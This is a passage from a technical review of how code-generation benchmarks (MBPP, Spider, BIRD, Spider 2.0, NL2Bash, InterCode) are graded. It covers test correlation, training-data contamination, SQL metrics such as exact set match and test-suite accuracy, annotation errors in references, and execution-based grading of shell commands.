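where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the tests' success in detecting errors. Take again a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs, which would pass 100 independent tests 0.6% of the time. If the correlation is 0.05, the 100 tests are worth only about 17, and the program passes 42% of the time. Even an unlimited number of such tests would be worth only 20, and the program would still pass 36% of the time.

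Ma and colleagues checked this on 1,840 programming-contest problems, using an average of 37 incorrect human submissions for each. As they added randomly generated tests, the share of wrong programs caught levelled off well below 100%. Contest problems are much harder than MBPP's, so the exact level does not apply to MBPP+, but the overlap between similar tests should affect it too.

### Solutions in the training data

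A model can pass a test because it saw the solution during training, which researchers call contamination. Austin and colleagues looked for this in their own training data and found little. Only 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%) had more than half the lines of their reference program in a single training document. But after MBPP was published, copies of it could end up in the training data of later models.

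Riddell and colleagues searched two large public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for programs resembling the reference programs of the 500 test problems. They first compared the text and kept the 500 closest matches for each problem, then ran a plagiarism detector, which compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names. If either comparison gave a perfect score of 100, they classed the solution as seen. By this standard, the Pile contained 3.6% of the solutions and the Stack 20.8%, even though the Stack had already been filtered to remove MBPP. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) reports from the same study that the figure for the Stack rises to 50.8% with a looser threshold of 80.

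The largest StarCoderBase model, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 test problems whose solutions it had seen there and 33.8% of the others. Those 104 problems might have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues checked how CodeGen-NL did on them. That model was trained on the Pile, which contained only two of the 104 solutions. It solved 11.5% of the 104 problems and 19.6% of all the test problems. The 104 problems were evidently not easier in general, so prior exposure is the more likely explanation for StarCoderBase's higher score on them.

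The label "seen" is imprecise. The plagiarism detector gave a perfect match score to two functions that do different things, one counting positive numbers and the other counting numbers at or below zero. Very short programs often have the same structure by coincidence, so the 20.8% includes more than copies of MBPP's solutions. The search could also have missed some copies, because it covered only one solution per problem and only part of the training data.

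*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes two indirect ways that models can gain an advantage even if copies of the problems are deleted from the training data. Developers train on synthetic exercises written by other models, and some of those exercises closely resemble MBPP problems. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that happen to suit the benchmark. When Matton and colleagues added one popular synthetic dataset to a model's training, its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but did not change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had written.

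All 28 models tested scored lower on LBPP than on MBPP. The drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, because LBPP's writers deliberately chose problems that a strong model could not solve. The changes in ranking are more informative. Command R+ beat Codestral 22B by 61% to 48% on MBPP but lost by 22% to 40% on LBPP. Scores on the two benchmarks were still strongly correlated overall, so MBPP was a reasonable guide to broad differences in ability, but it was a poor one for comparing two particular models.

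### Does MBPP still separate current models?

The largest set of recent scores comes from the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, published in March 2026. The table shows some of the report's MBPP scores alongside its LiveCodeBench scores, all as percentages. LiveCodeBench is a harder benchmark whose makers regularly add new problems to limit contamination.

| Model | MBPP, original tests | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench v6 |
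|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6 | 72.2 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 90.2 | 77.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.7 | 72.2 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 71.2 | 64.8 | 91.7 |

MBPP no longer usefully separates strong models. GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, have the same score on MBPP+, yet GPT-5.1 solves more than four times as many problems on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 3 Pro comes last on MBPP and first on LiveCodeBench. It also scored 100% on HumanEval, so its low MBPP score probably comes from something like how it formats answers or interprets vague requests, rather than an inability to write short functions.

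The stricter tests in MBPP+ lower the scores but don't make the ranking reliable. The best models reach about 84%, and some of their remaining failures are probably due to requests that don't specify what should happen in unusual cases. Small differences between scores also mean little, because with 378 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points in either direction.

MBPP scores from different papers may not come from the same test. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses 257 problems from the hand-verified set, which it describes as relatively easy by 2025 standards. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* uses the 378 tasks of MBPP+ but runs only the original assertions, and it warns against comparing its results with ordinary MBPP+ scores.

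MBPP is still somewhat useful for small models and for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In *Hunyuan 4B Pretrain*, Tencent reports MBPP scores of 43.4% for a base model with 0.5 billion parameters, 66.1% with 1.8 billion and 76.5% with 4 billion. The score then levels off, at 76.2% with 7 billion.

Developers were still publishing MBPP+ results in late 2026. LLM Reference's *MBPP+* page, which collects scores from developers' own reports, listed 27 models in November, with scores from 43.7% to 83.1%. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 81.5% and Tencent's Hy4 flash Base 73.7%. Results can be erratic even among smaller models. IBM's Granite 4.1 base models scored 68.3% with 3 billion parameters, 54.0% with 8 billion and 69.6% with 30 billion.

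MBPP can show differences between selection methods only when a model's candidates include both passing and failing programs, as they did for the Codex models in the 2022 studies. If almost all of a model's candidates pass, a random pick does almost as well as the best method.

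## What does returning the right result in Spider show?

Spider's grader runs the submitted query and the reference query on the same database and passes the submission if the results match. A match is good evidence that the query answers the question, but a wrong query can return the same rows by chance. The reference query can also be wrong, and then the grader may reject correct answers.

### The databases and the annotators' style

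Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing Spider's 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries. There are fewer queries than questions partly because the students worded some questions two ways. The questions cover 200 databases from 138 subject areas, such as colleges, flights and television shows. Yu and colleagues took about 70 of the databases from university courses, tutorials and similar sources, and built another 90 from Wikipedia tables. For the remaining 40 they had only a schema, so they filled the tables with generated data and corrected some of it by hand to make it look natural. The data affects grading because running a wrong query exposes the mistake only if the database contains rows that make its result differ from the correct query's.

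No test database appears in training. The training set has 146 databases, the development set 20 and the test set 40, including six databases from older datasets. Yu and colleagues also tried mixing the questions at random, so that a system could train and be tested on the same database. A system called TypeSQL then matched the reference query on 33.0% of the test questions, but on new databases it managed only 8.2%. The best system on new databases was SQLNet, with the 12.4% that became Spider's best-known early score. (The conference version of the paper gave the best score as 9.7%.)

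When several query patterns would give the same result, the annotators also all had to choose the same one, and a second annotator checked that they had. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid training systems on very different queries for similar questions. The rule also favours metrics that compare form. A system trained on thousands of Spider's queries can pick up the annotators' habits, so its correct answers will often have the same form as the reference. A general model that writes equally good SQL in another style will match less often.

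### Exact set match

Spider's original metric splits the submitted query and the reference query into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so `SELECT name, age` matches `SELECT age, name`. The submission passes only if every clause matches.

Exact set match ignores literal values, so `cylinders > 8` would pass for the question about cars with more than 4 cylinders. Yu and colleagues left values out because they expected users to check the values themselves, and because the systems of 2018 still struggled to choose the right columns and structure. According to *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions* (2021), even an incomplete query that cannot run sometimes scores well.

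The opposite error happens when a correct query has a different shape from the reference. One Spider question asks for the date of the most recent transcript. The reference sorts the dates and takes the first:

```sql
SELECT transcript_date FROM transcripts
ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1
```

One system wrote this instead:

```sql
SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM transcripts
```

Both queries find the latest date, but exact set match rejects the second because the clauses differ. Yu and colleagues expected this problem and proposed execution accuracy to complement exact set match.

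The official script also made grading errors. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports that the script wrongly accepted 3% to 4% of one study's predictions on the development questions, because it automatically replaced certain columns with the columns they refer to. It wrongly rejected about 4.8%, because Spider stores only one reference query per question.

### Execution on one database

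Running both queries and comparing their results avoids penalizing a correct query for its style, but it makes the score depend on the data. Yu and colleagues warned in 2018 that a wrong query could return the same result as the reference, such as an empty value.

Suppose a model misreads "more than 4 cylinders" as "at least 4" and writes `cylinders >= 4`. The table shows what happens on two small databases that differ in one cell.

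| | First database: cylinders | Second database: cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 8 | 8 |
| Car B | 6 | 6 |
| Car C | 6 | 4 |
| Car D | 3 | 3 |
| **Result of the reference, `> 4`** | 3 cars | 2 cars |
| **Result of the wrong query, `>= 4`** | 3 cars | 3 cars |

The wrong query passes on the first database because no car there has exactly four cylinders. It fails on the second because of car C. A benchmark that uses only the first database would count the model's answer as correct.

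Sparse data makes such coincidences more likely. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many different wrong queries may return nothing, and they all pass if the reference query also returns nothing. The 2022 selection studies graded Spider on a single database, so their scores may count some wrong queries as correct.

### Test-suite accuracy

The obvious remedy is to run the queries on more databases, but random ones would often miss the mistake. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, worked out how to choose a small set of databases that exposes as many likely mistakes as possible. For each reference query, their software does the following:

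1. It writes a set of near misses by changing one thing in the reference at a time. It might replace `>` with `>=`, raise a number by 1, swap one column for another or delete a condition. Spider's queries have 94 near misses each on average.
2. It generates a random database that fits the schema. Some of the values are purely random, but others come from the reference query or are close to values in it. A random integer would almost never be exactly 4, so without this step the software would rarely test the boundary.
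3. It runs the reference and the near misses on the new database. If a near miss that has survived every earlier database now gives a different result from the reference, the software keeps the database. Otherwise it throws the database away.
4. It repeats the last two steps, using 1,000 random databases for each schema.

A submitted query passes only if its result matches the reference query's result on every database in the final set. The next table shows the procedure for the cars question, with three near misses and four generated databases.

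| Cylinders in the database | Reference: `> 4` | Near miss: `>= 4` | Near miss: `> 5` | Near miss: no condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 6, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Keep: exposes the missing condition |
| 8, 6, 4, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Keep: exposes `>= 4` |
| 8, 8, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Discard: exposes nothing new |
| 8, 5, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Keep: exposes `> 5` |

On Spider's development questions, about 5% of the near misses returned the same result as the reference query on the original databases. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1% still matched. Most of those were equivalent to the reference, so they would match it on any database. For example, if a group has at least one row, its row count is more than 1 exactly when it is not equal to 1. The final sets contain 42 databases per question on average. Running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes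 on one processor, compared with just over a minute on the original databases.

Failing the test suite proves that a submission is not equivalent to the reference, since the two differ on at least one database. Passing is weaker evidence that they are equivalent. Zhong and colleagues read 100 queries that passed the test suite but failed exact set match, and all 100 were equivalent to their references. With a sample that small, the true error rate for such queries could still be as high as 3%.

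The near misses all come from the reference, so the procedure isn't designed to catch a condition that a model adds. Zhong and colleagues found one such case among about 200,000 predictions for WikiSQL, an older and simpler benchmark. The model had added a condition that a value be above 10, and every generated database happened to satisfy it.

Testing on random data can also reject a sensible query, because the data may break rules that aren't in the schema. In a table of basketball results, the winner column should agree with the scores, but a random database might record a win for team A with a lower score than team B's. A query that used the scores would then be marked wrong if the reference query used the winner column.

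### How often the simpler metrics are wrong

Zhong and colleagues judged the simpler metrics against test-suite accuracy. They used predictions from 21 systems submitted to Spider's leaderboard, whose accuracies ranged from under 40% to over 70%. They fixed a bug in the exact-match script and ignored errors in literal values, since exact set match does not check them. The table gives the average error rates as percentages of all questions.

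| Difficulty | Exact set match: right queries rejected | Exact set match: wrong queries accepted | One database: wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Hard | 4.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Extra hard | 3.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| All | 2.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

For the worst-affected systems, exact set match rejected correct queries on 8.1% of questions, and single-database execution accepted wrong ones on 9.0%. These percentages are of all questions, so the percentage of accepted queries that are wrong is higher. If a system scored 70% under single-database execution and 6.5 points of that were false positives, about one in eleven of its accepted queries would be wrong.

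False positives become more common as the queries get harder, probably because a long query has more conditions and the database needs suitable rows to test each of them. One system's false positive rate reached 17.6% on the extra-hard questions.

Single-database execution was nevertheless much better than the official exact-match script at ranking the systems. Zhong and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Single-database execution had a tau of 0.98 with test-suite accuracy, so the two metrics ordered about 99% of the pairs the same way. The official script had a tau of only 0.40, which means it agreed with test-suite accuracy on about 70% of the pairs. Fixing a bug that made the script ignore the conditions linking one table to another raised its tau to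 0.91. On the extra-hard questions, the tau for single-database execution fell to 0.82.

### Does the choice of metric change the ranking?

The 21 systems in that comparison date from 2020 or earlier. Large language models made style matter more, because they can write good SQL without training on Spider. Between May 2020 and March 2023, the best execution accuracy on Spider's hidden test set rose from 53.5% to 85.3%, while the best exact set match rose only from 65.6% to 74.0%.

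Which system ranked first on Spider in March 2023 depended on the metric. Pourreza and Rafiei's DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4 to break a question into smaller steps, had the highest execution accuracy, while a system fine-tuned on Spider had the highest exact set match.

RESDSQL, another fine-tuned system, shows the same shift. Its largest version ranks second by exact set match on the development questions, with 80.5%, in *Text-To-SQL on spider*, a public list of results. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists its execution accuracy on the same questions as 84.1%, below all four GPT-4 systems with development scores in that paper's comparison, which range from 85.0% to 87.0%. Those four may have made fewer mistakes, but exact set match would also penalise them for not writing in the annotators' style. Direct comparisons are now hard to find because newer papers, including *SQLoom*,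 often report only execution accuracy.

The highest exact set match score on the public list is 81.6%, from a 2024 model on the development questions. The best system of 2018 scored 12.4% on the test questions. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the highest execution accuracy on the test set is 89.2%, from their own small model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and which they trained to prefer correct queries over near misses.

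A model can get a low execution score for reasons other than being bad at SQL. Fu and colleagues tested general models without any training on Spider, and the best one scored about 75% on the development questions. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were among the worst. Most of their failed answers contained no final query because the models had reached the length limit. For this reason, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters scored below a version with 8 billion.

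### Wrong references and strict comparisons

All three metrics depend on the reference query being right. One of Spider's development questions asks for airlines with "at least 10 flights", but its reference ends with `HAVING count(*) > 10`, which leaves out airlines with exactly ten. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* found mistakes like this in the references for seven development questions, or 0.7%.

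As with MBPP+, stricter testing can make a mistake in the reference more damaging. If no airline in the original database has exactly ten flights, a correct query with `>= 10` returns the same rows as the faulty reference, which uses `> 10`, and passes. But `>= 10` is one of the near misses of `> 10`, so the test-suite procedure searches for a database on which the two return different results. If it finds one, the correct query fails. Adding databases helps the grader detect queries that disagree with the reference, but it doesn't help determine which query is right.

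The 0.7% estimate covers only plainly wrong queries. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GBV-SQL*, used a much broader definition that also included ambiguous questions and faulty data. They counted 245 flawed items among the 1,034 development questions, and their own system had failed 183 of them. Removing all 245 raised its score from 79.6% to 96.5%. The higher score probably overstates the system's ability, because any doubtful question that the reviewers classed as flawed was excluded, and the system had failed most of those.

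Some of the flaws are clear, though. In a database about flights, many text values contain stray spaces. A reference query that looks for an airport code without the space finds nothing, so the grader passes a careless query that also finds nothing and rejects one that allows for the space and finds the flights.

Fu and colleagues corrected 378 items in Spider's training data. In 163 of them, the largest group, the model's answer was correct but the comparison of results had rejected it. In another 108, the question did not specify exactly what to return, and the reference had extra or missing columns.

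Extra columns are a common source of dispute. If someone asks who the oldest person is, a query that returns both the name and the age is arguably helpful, but it fails if the reference returns only the name. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes replacing the single pass or fail with two scores: the share of returned cells that are correct, and the share of required cells that the query returned. The query above would get 50% on the first and 100% on the second. This would separate a harmless addition from a wrong answer, although the reference still determines which cells count as correct.

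### BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD and Spider 2.0 are harder successors to Spider, and both have led to similar disputes on a larger scale. BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases, with messier data and hints about specialist terms. Its grader runs the predicted query and the reference query on one database and checks whether they return the same set of rows, ignoring order and duplicates.

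In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) tested how many of BIRD's accepted answers were equivalent to the reference. They translated each pair of queries into logical constraints and had a solver search for a database on which the results would differ, rather than generating databases at random. They limited the search to five rows per table, because no method can settle equivalence for all SQL queries. Whenever the solver found such a database, they ran both queries on it to confirm the difference.

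They applied this test to ten systems, and every score fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. But the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers examined 50 of the leading system's queries that had passed BIRD's test but failed theirs. The main problem was the reference in most cases, the submitted query in only 26%, and an ambiguous question in another 10%.

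One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference contains this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The reference query's author evidently meant to exclude two codes, `-` and `+-`. But the database software treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the first. A submitted query correctly excluded both. The two queries return the same date of birth on BIRD's database, so the mistake went unnoticed. They return different results on the solver's database, where the correct query is marked wrong. This was one of 36 questions on which all ten systems passed BIRD's test but failed the stricter one. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the reference to be at fault in 31 of them.

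In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the questions and reference queries. An AI agent checked each item by running queries and reported possible errors, and human experts decided which were real. The team found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used subset. The most common errors came from misunderstanding the database, such as forgetting that an event can have several rows in the budget table. The total also includes ambiguous questions, so it doesn't mean that over half the reference queries return wrong results.

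To see how much this affected rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.32. Sampling is unlikely to explain most of the change, because the ranking on the same 100 questions before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. Still, in a sample this small, a few answers can move a system several places.

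In the same experiment, Jin and colleagues also added rows to the database for six of the questions so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. Leaving out those rows hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.95. Six questions can't move a ranking far, but the result fits Klopfenstein and colleagues' finding that, on BIRD, faulty references and questions seem to distort the comparison more than lucky matches do.

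Spider 2.0 moves the task to company-scale databases, which average 812 columns in the version called Spider 2.0-Snow. Jin and colleagues checked the 121 questions in that version that have public reference queries and found errors in 76 of them (62.8%). In seven cases, a submission could pass only if it removed quotation marks from its output, though the question had not asked for them to be removed.

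XLANG Lab's leaderboard, which covers all 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, nevertheless had a top score of 90.31 by the end of May 2026. The audit used references from August 2025, and the benchmark's makers updated them that October, which may have removed some of the errors. Others may not affect the results on the stored data. Developers may also have learned what the grader expected, including any remaining mistakes. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

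## Can NL2Bash be graded by execution?

NL2Bash can't be graded by execution in its original form, because it contains English requests and the commands that answer them, but not the files those commands need. Researchers have since made a few hundred requests testable, but this took more work than running Python or SQL, and the first attempt contained many mistakes.

### A corpus of one-line commands

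Lin and colleagues hired ten freelancers who knew shell scripting to collect commands from forums, tutorials, blogs and course materials. For each command, the freelancer copied a one-sentence description from the web page or wrote one. They collected 12,609 pairs. A cleaning script then removed commands that had invalid syntax or used loops, variables or other features that depend on context, which left 9,305 pairs. Every command fits on one line, though it can join several utilities with pipes (`|`), which pass each utility's output to the next as input.

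The commands use 102 utilities. The most common is `find`, which searches for files and appears 6,268 times, followed by `xargs` with 1,047. This imbalance comes from a trial stage in which the freelancers collected only commands containing `find`. A score on NL2Bash therefore depends heavily on how well a model writes `find` commands. Most requests have just one stored answer, and the average is 1.09 per request.

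To check data quality, two freelancers reviewed 100 training pairs written by others. They found errors in 15, so the true error rate is probably between 9% and 23%. Some descriptions contained mistyped names, and others left out what an option does. One description specifies all the executables under a directory, but its command also lists subdirectories, because Linux uses the same permission for running a file and entering a directory. In 13 of the 15 pairs, the annotator had misread only one token. An error that small barely affects a BLEU score, but it can change the reference command's result, causing an execution test to reject correct answers.

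### What the human graders found

Lin and colleagues had three programmers independently judge whether each system's full commands and templates were correct, then took the majority vote. A template is the command's utilities and options without arguments such as file names. A version of CopyNet, a neural network that can copy pieces of the request into the command, had the highest full-command accuracy on the test set, at 36%, and got the template right for 49% of requests. Tellina, an older system that fills in arguments using hand-written rules, got the full command right for 27% and the template right for 53%.

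The researchers also computed BLEU scores for seven systems, which differed in whether they wrote commands one character, one token or one sub-token (a piece of a token) at a time.

| System | BLEU, out of 100 | Full command correct, according to programmers |
|---|---|---|
| CopyNet, sub-tokens | 55.3 | 31% |
| CopyNet, characters | 49.1 | 25% |
| Seq2Seq, characters | 49.1 | 24% |
| Tellina | 46 | 29% |
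| Seq2Seq, sub-tokens | 46 | 19% |
| CopyNet, tokens | 44.9 | 21% |
| Seq2Seq, tokens | 36.1 | 10% |

BLEU placed both character-level models above Tellina, while the programmers placed them below it. The evidence for this reversal is thin. The BLEU scores cover the full development set, but the programmers graded only 100 examples from it, and Tellina's lead over the character-level Seq2Seq model was just five commands. The two systems that tied at a BLEU score of 46 are stronger evidence that BLEU can miss a difference in quality, because one wrote ten more correct commands than the other. Still, BLEU was a fair guide to large differences, though a poor one to small differences. It agreed with the programmers on 16 of the 21 pairs of systems, reversed three and tied two.

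BLEU can give a high score to a wrong command. When asked to add executable permission to "pretty-print", the character-level model wrote `chmod +x prety-printf`. This command fails unless a file with that misspelled name exists, yet its character-level BLEU score against the reference is 0.91 out of 1.

Results like these led Lin and colleagues to warn about BLEU. They suggested running commands in a virtual environment and comparing the results, but left that to future work.

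### Why later studies still used BLEU

Human grading was too expensive to repeat often, so Lin and colleagues had the programmers grade all seven systems on only 100 examples. A selection study has many more results to grade. Shi and colleagues, for example, compared several selection methods at many sample sizes, using five groups of samples each time. Grading by execution would have required a set of files and a check for each request, and nobody had built them.

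Shi and colleagues also cited the NL2Bash paper as a precedent for using character-level BLEU. To choose among candidates without execution results, they split each command into tokens with a parser, a program that analyses syntax, and used token-level BLEU to estimate whether two commands would do the same thing. If the parser couldn't read a command, they treated it as one that wouldn't run.

### What makes shell commands hard to run

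The most basic obstacle is missing files. `chmod +x pretty-print` fails on any computer without a file called `pretty-print`. *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the arguments in the original NL2Bash commands with standard values and ran the commands in a virtual machine. Only 2,360, or 22.8%, finished without an error within half a second. Many of the others may work on a computer with the right files. A command can also finish without an error and achieve nothing. For example, `cd .` moves the user to the directory they are already in.

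A SQL query in Spider only reads a database, but a shell command may delete, move or overwrite files, so the grader has to check the file system as well as the printed output. When Westenfelder and colleagues asked a small Llama model to remove empty folders, it wrote a suitable command but then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which corrupted the test environment by deleting a special file that many programs rely on.

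Some results depend on when or where a command runs. A request for files changed in the last two days will have a different answer next week. In a newly built test environment, every file may be new, so a command that wrongly searches the last 200 days would return the same list and pass. The results of commands that contact other computers depend on the state of the network and those computers.

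Even when two commands find the same information, they may print it differently. NL2Bash stores three answers to the request "display the 5 largest files in the current directory and its sub-directories":

```bash
find . -type f | sort -nk 5,5 | tail -5
du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5
find . -type f -printf '%s %p\n' | sort -rn | head -n5
```

Suppose the directory contains six files, `a.txt` to `f.txt`, with sizes of 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 kilobytes. On a typical Linux system, the commands print the following lines.

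| First command | Second command | Third command |
|---|---|---|
| `./b.txt` | `88 .` | `24576 ./a.txt` |
| `./c.txt` | `24 ./a.txt` | `20480 ./b.txt` |
| `./d.txt` | `20 ./b.txt` | `16384 ./c.txt` |
| `./e.txt` | `16 ./c.txt` | `12288 ./d.txt` |
| `./f.txt` | `12 ./d.txt` | `8192 ./e.txt` |

Only the third command fulfills the request. The first sorts by the fifth column of its input, but `find` prints only one column here, so the files come out in alphabetical order and the largest is missing. The second includes directories, so the current directory comes first and the fifth file is left out. Running the commands exposes these mistakes, which are easy to miss when reading the code. But a grader that required identical output would reject the third command if the benchmark used either of the others as the reference.

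Fixing the references wouldn't fully solve the problem. A correct command could print sizes in bytes, print them in kilobytes or leave them out, and the request doesn't specify which. MBPP avoids most of this ambiguity because its assertions show the form of the output.

### Comparing the structure of commands

The first large attempt to replace BLEU on this task also graded commands without running them. In 2020 the organisers of the NLC2CMD machine-learning competition combined NL2Bash with new requests, many from users of Tellina. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes their metric, which compares the utilities and flags (options such as `-name`) in two commands and ignores the arguments.

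The metric goes through the utilities in order. If a utility differs from the one in the same position in the reference, that position scores −1. If the utilities match, the metric compares the submission's set of flags, $F_s$, with the reference's set, $F_r$:

$$S_F = \frac{2\,|F_s \cap F_r| - |F_s \cup F_r|}{\max(|F_s|, |F_r|)}$$

The position then scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + S_F)$, which is 1 if the flags are identical. The command's score is the average over all positions, multiplied by the confidence (from 0 to 1) that the system assigned to the command. Systems could submit up to five commands per request, and if any scored above zero, only the highest score counted.

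The earlier command that deletes old log files uses the flags `-type`, `-name`, `-mtime` and `-delete`. The version with its conditions reordered is no longer penalized and correctly scores 1. The version that only lists the files has three of the four flags, so $S_F$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. But the version with `-7` instead of `+7`, which deletes the wrong files, also scores 1 because the metric ignores arguments.

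The metric also penalises correct commands that use different utilities from the reference. One competition request was to delete all empty files. The reference found the files with `find` and passed them through `xargs` to `rm`, while the winning team's first answer used `find` with the `-delete` option. That answer works, but it scores below zero.

Agarwal and colleagues considered execution but ruled it out for practical reasons. The test set grew during the competition, so they couldn't prepare an environment for each request in advance, and a command without arguments doesn't specify what to run. They also argued that a correct template is useful in itself because users can fill in their own file names.

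The winning team scored 0.532, compared with 0.138 for Tellina. The gap exaggerates the progress because the organisers had not retrained Tellina for the new metric. The scale runs from −1 to 1 and includes partial credit, so these scores aren't percentages of correct commands. Another team found the most similar requests in the training data and returned the commands paired with them. Its best version scored 0.472, and 0.043 of that came from lowering its stated confidence on difficult requests rather than from finding better commands.

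Fu, Teng and colleagues, some of whom were on the winning team, later used execution to build a larger dataset, confusingly named NL2CMD. Their software generated more than a million commands from the Linux manual pages for 38 utilities, filled in the arguments and ran the commands in a virtual machine. It discarded any that failed or took longer than half a second. After further filtering, 71,705 remained, and a model wrote an English description for each.

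Running the commands showed that they worked without an error, but not that the descriptions matched them. Fu, Teng and colleagues went back to the competition's metric to grade models on the new dataset, because building a simulated environment for some 10,000 different situations was beyond their project's scope. A model trained on NL2Bash scored 52.3% on NL2Bash and −6.7% on the new dataset. ChatGPT scored 80.6% on NL2Bash without any solved examples, though its training data may have included some of the commands, since they came from public web pages.

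### InterCode's file systems

For InterCode, Yang and colleagues did run commands from NL2Bash. They started with 1,000 and removed those that wouldn't run on Linux or needed unsupported utilities such as `ssh`. They added specific file names and paths to vague requests. The remaining 200 tasks fell into four groups. Three groups each had their own file system, with folders, hidden files and awkward file names for the commands to act on, and the fourth needed no particular files.

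InterCode runs the submission and the reference in Docker containers, a kind of sandbox that software can reset after each task. The grader then compares three things: the printed output, the list of files that each command added, changed or deleted, and the contents of the files that both commands changed. The score is

$$R = 0.34\,s + 0.33\,\bigl(1 - \operatorname{erf}(m)\bigr) + 0.33\,c$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the outputs, $m$ is the number of missing or unnecessary file changes, and $c$ is the share of jointly changed files with the right contents. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as $m$ grows. If the two commands changed no files in common, $c$ counts as 1. A submission that prints the right output but misses the only required file change therefore gets 0.34 + 0.05 + 0.33, or 0.72. The partial score overstates how well such a command did, but InterCode's success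 rate counts only perfect scores.

GPT-4 solved 34.0% of the tasks on its first attempt, and GPT-3.5 solved 34.5%. With up to ten turns, in which it could read the output of its previous commands, GPT-4 solved 48.5%. The software stopped as soon as the grader gave a perfect score, so the 48.5% partly measures whether any of up to ten attempts was correct, as pass@k does. A real user would not have the grader's score to decide when to stop.

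InterCode's grader used the version-control program Git to detect changes, and Git doesn't record empty folders or most permission settings, so it could miss some mistakes. A perfect score also required exactly the same output as the reference, so a correct command that printed the answer in another format couldn't get one.

Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 pairs in the InterCode data and found that 102 had errors and another 11 were duplicates, together making up half the dataset. The request was at fault in 57 pairs, the reference command in 67 and the environment in 32, and some pairs had more than one kind of error. Yang and colleagues had checked that every reference command ran and earned a perfect score, but this couldn't reveal a command that did the wrong thing, because a reference always matches itself. Westenfelder and colleagues also found a bug in the script that reset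 the containers, which let differences build up between the two file systems.

### Testing the graders themselves

Westenfelder and colleagues corrected what they could and added new tasks. Their final set has 300 requests, each with two different correct commands, and took over 100 hours to create and verify. The second command let them test the graders, because a good grader should accept both commands for a request as equivalent. To create pairs that a grader should reject, they shifted one column of the dataset by ten rows, which paired each command with one written for a different request.

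| Grader | Equivalent pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that were equivalent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC2CMD metric | 20% | 98% | 60% |
| BLEU | 39% | 99% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads the commands | 51% | 100% | 76% |
| Embedding model compares the commands | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| Run the commands, compare words in the output | 65% | 99% | 82% |
| Run the commands, compare embeddings of the output | 83% | 97% | 90% |
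| Run the commands, GPT-4 judges the output | 91% | 99% | 95% |

With a pass mark of 0.75, BLEU rejected 61% of the correct alternatives, and the competition's metric rejected 80%. Running the commands and comparing the words in their output, roughly as InterCode does, still rejected 35%. GPT-4 did much better when given the request and the output, because it could recognise the same answer in a different format. The test used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better still.

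The table is weaker evidence of how often each grader accepts a wrong command, because the non-equivalent pairs came from different requests. Most of them looked nothing alike and were easy to reject, whereas a model's mistakes are often much closer to the right answer. BLEU accepted almost no non-equivalent pairs in this experiment, but at character level it gives 0.94 to the log command that deletes the wrong files.

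Westenfelder and colleagues then used the embedding-based grader with execution to test language models. GPT-4o did best, solving 74% of the tasks. Its true success rate may have been higher, because the same grader had rejected 17% of the correct pairs in the earlier test. Many of the small models' failures came from formatting. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 17% when the grader tried to run its whole reply, and 49% when the researchers used a slightly different prompt and extracted the command from the surrounding text.

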